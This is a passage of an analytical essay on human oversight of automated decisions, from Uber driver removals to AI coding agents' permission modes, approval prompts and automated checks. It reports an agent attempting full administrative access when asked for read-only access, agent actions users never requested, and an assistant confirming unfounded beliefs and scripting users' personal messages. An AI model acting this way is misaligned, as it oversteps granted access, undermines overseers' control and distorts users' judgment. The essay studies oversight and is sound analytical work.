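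A second reviewer may add less protection than it seems. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 innocent drivers, and each reviewer would recognise half of them as innocent. If both must agree before an account closes and their mistakes are unrelated, 25 innocent drivers lose their accounts (100 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the second reviewer follows the first, 50 do. If both see only the suspicious route and neither asks about the closed road, nearly all 100 may lose their accounts. Requiring two reviewers to agree protects drivers only to the extent that each has information that the software and the other reviewer lack.

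Uber could measure this by slipping cases of drivers it knows to be innocent into the reviewers' queue and counting how many the reviewers clear. Publishing the result would provide much better evidence of meaningful review than a protocol does. The AP moved some way towards such a standard in March 2025, when it proposed guidance requiring that reviewers have real authority to overrule an algorithm and use it when warranted.

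The appeal court also ordered Uber to explain the removals, and Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 the district court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, or 146 days at €4,000 a day, for failing to give two drivers enough information, as WageIndicator reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023). A driver who doesn't know why the software flagged a trip can't tell a reviewer what it got wrong.

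### Approving the system before anyone uses it

Green thinks lawmakers should stop relying on such reviewers. The 41 policies he surveyed take three approaches. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. He thinks none of these approaches has good evidence behind it, because most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies expect. He also argues that the policies do harm, because having a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and gives the agency and the vendor someone to blame when it goes wrong.

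Findings from other fields support him. Automation bias led experienced radiologists to accept wrong suggestions, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A human reviewer can make decisions less accurate by conscientiously overriding the algorithm, or leave them unchanged by passively accepting its output.

Green would move the scrutiny earlier. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, a government agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that people can provide it and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would have to publish this justification and could not use the system until a democratic review had approved it. A system that violated basic rights or was too unreliable would be unacceptable even with a human reviewer.

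This would have made some agencies justify their tools before using them. Poland's ministry would have had to show that its profiles measured something, and Australia's health department would have had to show that a formula it forbade assessors to override gave people the right level of care. But agencies would write their own justifications, which can be selective, as the Polish ministry's defence of its tool and the Robodebt proposal were. Approval in advance would need reviewers who could demand the data and the legal advice, and who had no stake in the budget savings.

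Green's proposal also suits governments better than companies. Voters have a claim to decide how a welfare agency treats them, but it isn't obvious who should approve Uber's rating cut-off. A regulator could approve it, or Uber could negotiate it with drivers' representatives. European law already includes parts of Green's proposal. The GDPR requires companies to assess high-risk uses of data in advance, though they seldom have to publish the assessment. The platform work directive requires platforms to evaluate their systems' effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

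### What a reviewer can add

Much of the research behind Green's critique concerns people who see the same case as the algorithm and try to make a better prediction. A driver's appeal can be different because the driver may know facts the software lacked, such as a closed road, a passenger who changed the destination or a phone that lost its signal. A reviewer who checks these facts can correct the decision without having better judgment than the software.

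The public benefit systems give some support for this. Australian home-care reviews, which can consider missing information, often change the result, while South Africa's grant appeals, which exclude new evidence, almost always fail, according to the litigants. The two programmes differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if new information is the main reason reviews change decisions.

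Biber agrees with Green that human oversight can't make an unlawful or unnecessary system legitimate. She still considers oversight crucial, partly because a person can forgive a trivial mistake, such as a misspelt name or a wrong date on a benefit form, that software may treat as a failure to qualify. Review also leaves a record, so if reviewers keep clearing drivers whom the same rule flagged, the company and any regulator who asks for the figures learn that the rule is bad. Approval before use can't provide that information, because some faults appear only after the system has been applied to thousands of people.

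However, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for a human being when an automated system makes a decision about them, according to an AP survey published in April 2026 and reported by PPC Land. A review that starts only when someone complains will miss many of these people, and the mistakes it finds will disproportionately be ones that affect people with the time and confidence to object.

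Reviewing decisions before they take effect covers everyone, but it costs more and becomes impractical as decisions multiply. Uber might be able to have a person review every suspension, but it could hardly do the same for every fare, and drivers are now challenging fares too. In September 2026 they launched a European class action over pay-setting, as Booth (2026) reports in *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*. In a claim recorded in the Dutch court register Rechtspraak, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when software alone sets the payment for each trip and chooses the driver.

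The Amsterdam appeal judges gave that argument some support in 2023. TaxiPoint quotes their view that Uber's pricing system affects drivers considerably because it applies to every passenger they carry, so many small decisions add up to an income. If the Dutch courts now find a breach, Uber couldn't realistically have a person review each trip. It would have to fit within one of the exceptions and let drivers contest their pay afterwards, or change how the formula sets their pay.

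## AI agents and assistants in everyday work

An AI agent can take hundreds of small actions in an afternoon, so approving each one is about as impractical as reviewing every Uber fare. Agents are also gaining capability faster than any other system people now delegate decisions to. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a programming agent called Claude Code. The company can see how people use its products, but it also profits when they delegate more.

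### What an agent may do alone

Agents act through tools, such as commands that open a file, run a program or send a message. Suppose an accountant asks Claude Code to fix a payroll script that miscalculates overtime. The agent reads the script, changes a few lines, tests the new version against old payslips and tries again if the test fails. A permission setting determines which of these steps need her approval.

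| Setting | What happens before an action |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user approves each file change and command |
| Allow rule | Commands of a kind the user has listed run without a prompt |
| Auto mode | A separate program checks the action and blocks it if it looks risky |
| Bypass | The agent acts without asking |

Claude Code can run the same model under all four settings, so it is a working example of the design choice that Feng and colleagues outlined.

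The checking program in auto mode looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed at systems outside the user's own. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to needing manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but it tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the program blocked the attempt.

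Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file change and command by default (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Enterprise customers and those using Claude through a cloud provider at first had to switch it on themselves. Two programmers could therefore use the same model with different defaults because their employers had different contracts.

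### Why people approve fewer steps

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in, although they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks.

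Turn length at the 99.9th percentile also rose, from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

These changes could come from better models, more experienced users or a different product. Anthropic doubts that models are the whole explanation, because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new release. This is fairly weak evidence, since users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, each at their own pace, so several sudden improvements could still produce a smooth curve. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That fits the capability explanation, but the staff were also gaining experience over those months.

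Comparing new and experienced users doesn't isolate the effect of experience either. Someone who reaches 750 sessions evidently likes the agent and may have been more willing to trust it from the start. They were also probably using a newer model by then than at session 50.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of users from that of models. It covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt set off about 5 actions, compared with about 12 for an expert's. Each step up the scale was still associated with 9% more actions after adjustments for the month, the model family, the user's occupation, and the kind and value of the work.

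The adjusted gap of 9% per step compounds to about 41% over four steps, compared with 140% before adjustment. Much of the unadjusted gap therefore seems to come from what experts work on, when they do it and which models they use. The remainder suggests that people who know more delegate more to the same model. But expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with the agent. Claude also used the precision of people's instructions to judge their expertise, and precise instructions may let an agent work for longer regardless of the writer's expertise.

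The product also mattered, because it required manual approval by default unless users changed a setting. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run unprompted, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Anthropic's August change to the default thus partly caught up with what its customers were already doing. The change also provides a useful test of the default's effect. If sessions without manual approval rose sharply in mid-August among people who had never changed their settings, and no new model arrived that week, the new default would be the most likely cause.

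The evidence so far suggests that all three explanations are partly true, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine an agent's autonomy.

Anthropic also argues that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the first figure measures how hard a task is for a human and the second measures how long the agent runs. METR's estimate is also for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. An employer who supervises an agent on work it fails half the time is responding sensibly to its capability, so some of the apparent lag may be justified caution.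 Newer models released since then may have widened or narrowed the gap.

### What approval prompts catch

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so careful reviewers would also approve most of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can assess, while a prompt may show one line of code in the middle of a long task.

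Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers' decisions and the automated check's decisions on the same commands were as follows:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
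| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers also became less attentive, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The procedure gave people formal authority over every action but left them with little in practice.

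The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a real database. Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because people who choose auto mode may do different work and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

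A check that blocks dangerous commands may also block harmless ones, which the 89% figure doesn't measure. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Gusto had adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

These results support part of Green's criticism of human oversight, but they don't show that people add nothing. In the 2026 study of expertise, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. The accountant, for example, would decide what counts as overtime, and the agent would decide how to write the calculation.

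Even the 70% may overstate users' control. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches it had proposed. A user who picks one has made a planning decision, but the agent has gained some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

### Work that is easy to check

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the 998,481 actions that Anthropic sampled from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent. This may be because programmers can run code and see whether it works, which gives them fast feedback like that of hurricane forecasters. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

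The figure exaggerates the difference, though, because it counts actions instead of jobs. Suppose a programming job takes 50 actions and every other job takes 5. If half of all actions are in software, programming makes up only one job in eleven. Programmers also built the first agents and already do all their work on computers, so they might have adopted agents first even if code were hard to check.

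People are increasingly using agents for work where it is less obvious how to test the results. Between October 2025 and April 2026, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Among sessions that produced code, 29% of those run by people outside software occupations ended in a success with evidence in the record, such as a passed test, nearly matching the 34% for people in software occupations. This comparison relies on code, so it doesn't show that a lawyer can check an agent's legal reasoning as easily as a programmer can check a program.

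People also appeared to be less involved in harder work, taking part in 87% of actions on the simplest API tasks but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. These complex tasks involve too many steps for anyone to approve each one. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to involve a person and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the real shares involving a person are probably lower.

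If ease of checking explained deference everywhere, people would rarely rely on AI for decisions about their relationships. Some rely on it heavily.

### Handing over personal decisions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's consumer assistant from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for three kinds of distortion:

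- Reality distortion, as when the assistant confirms a user's unfounded belief that colleagues are spying on her.
- Value judgment distortion, as when a user relies on the assistant to tell her whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion, as when a user has the assistant write her messages to a partner and sends them unchanged.

Each had four levels, from none to severe. Asking whether to send a message now would be mild action distortion, while handing over many decisions in different areas of life would be severe. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, including purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest.

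| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for the other two kinds | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 each |
| Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions had actually been distorted | 0.018% |

The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health or society, and under 1% in those about software. Some users asked for romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges and received exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Some of these users later expressed regret and wrote that the messages hadn't sounded like them.

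At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. But rare events are hard to count. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the conversations rated severe. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, which supports the general pattern more than the exact number of severe cases. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice often don't return to say so.

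In this study, deference alone doesn't count as disempowerment, and not every loss of skill does. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is no less able to act on her values. Harari's Google Maps users probably wouldn't count as disempowered either.

The results do not fit easily with the idea that algorithms gain authority mainly through a visible record of good advice. Users who had the assistant write their personal messages could learn little about how well other messages would have worked. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential also received more approval than average. An assistant can earn trust by confirming what someone already believes, whether or not it is right. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds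 of people who give ratings may also have changed.

The study covers single conversations between consumers and one company's assistant. It therefore can't show whether an employer requires staff to follow AI advice, whether an agency has removed their power to override it, or whether an institution still depends on human workers. Those questions are central to the theory of gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between such conversations and gradual disempowerment, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that no longer reflects the values of the people on the team. To test this, researchers would have to follow organisations over time and record who could reverse an AI-influenced decision and how often anyone did.

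### Who sets the limits

Control over agents is divided among several parties, none of which sees the whole arrangement:

| Party | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves and which settings it starts with | Anthropic made auto mode the default |
| Cloud supplier | The terms of access, and with the developer, when new defaults arrive | Auto mode stayed optional at first on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds |
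| Employer | Which settings staff may use | Garner Health made auto mode the default for its 550 employees |
| User | Which actions to exempt and when to interrupt | Users wrote allow rules to avoid prompts |

An employer's administrator can fix one setting for everyone or switch auto mode off, but the employer also takes on considerable responsibility for a system whose behaviour the developer shaped. Microsoft tells its cloud customers that even when they buy a finished AI application, they must set policies for its use and make sure that someone reviews its output. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that it was working with more than 40 organisations on common standards for AI transparency. It acknowledged that companies often can't reconstruct what a model did between a request and its result, which would make the result harder to review.

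In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, called MAI, which Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes. The code takes priority over the policies of the business that runs the model, which take priority over the user's instructions. A model must accept correction and shutdown, use only the access a task needs, and stop when its authorisation expires. Neither the business nor the user can waive these requirements.

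Microsoft's draft AI rulebook explicitly ranks human control above capability. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task if finishing it would mean breaking a rule. Microsoft accepts that its models may be less general, autonomous or capable as a result, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). One of the company's planned tests checks that the model declines to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Doing either would be close to what Sharma and colleagues call action distortion.

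Microsoft had not yet used the code to train its models, and planned to revise it after a six-week public consultation so that it could guide development from 2027. The first example tests are conversations generated with one of Microsoft's own models. They may show whether a model answers correctly in a short exchange, but they are a poor guide to whether an agent stays within its permissions after hours of work.

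*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) also points out that the code covers only the models Microsoft makes, not those it hosts. A company that runs Claude through Microsoft's cloud would get an agent that follows Anthropic's rules. And because no law requires the code, Microsoft can weaken it at any time.

### Whether competition will wear the limits down

Kulveit and colleagues would expect it to be weakened. A customer whose MAI agent abandons a task can try a rival's agent that completes it, and Microsoft would lose the sale. The ratings Sharma and colleagues analysed suggest a similar pressure on consumer assistants, because users may like an assistant less if a company trains it to hand personal decisions back to them.

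Claude Code's default seems to fit this prediction. Anthropic took auto mode from trial to default in under five months. It advertised that adopters on its business plans completed about 25% more code submissions, though more productive programmers may have been quicker to switch. It also published tests in which auto mode did better than the equivalent from OpenAI, its main rival. AI companies' statements suggest that they feel the pressure. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had renewed calls for the industry to pace AI development, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wanted the laboratories to coordinate. A company that could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage would have less reason to ask its competitors to slow down too.

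Some evidence also supports the slower change that Kapoor and colleagues expect. Users still made most of the planning decisions by spring 2026, and business customers got more time than individuals to consider the new default. In August Anthropic hoped to extend auto mode to business customers within about a month. In late October, as it prepared to bring the setting to most of its Claude apps, it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations' default changed.

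Slow adoption delays the effects of competition but may not prevent them. The share of Claude Code sessions spent on writing and analysis doubled in about half a year, which is fast compared with clinicians' adoption of statistical formulas. Whether delegation can be undone may matter more than how quickly it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An administrator can still turn off auto mode with one setting, but that option will be less useful if the company no longer employs anyone who could do the work without it.

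Plan approval would test the competition argument better than the disappearing approval prompt. The prompt is a poor test because it caught few dangerous commands and the automated check that replaced it caught far more. Users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently exercise judgment when reviewing them, and waiting for their answer takes time. If developers drop plan approval to keep up with faster rivals while users are still rejecting plans at a similar rate, competition will have removed a form of control that people were using.
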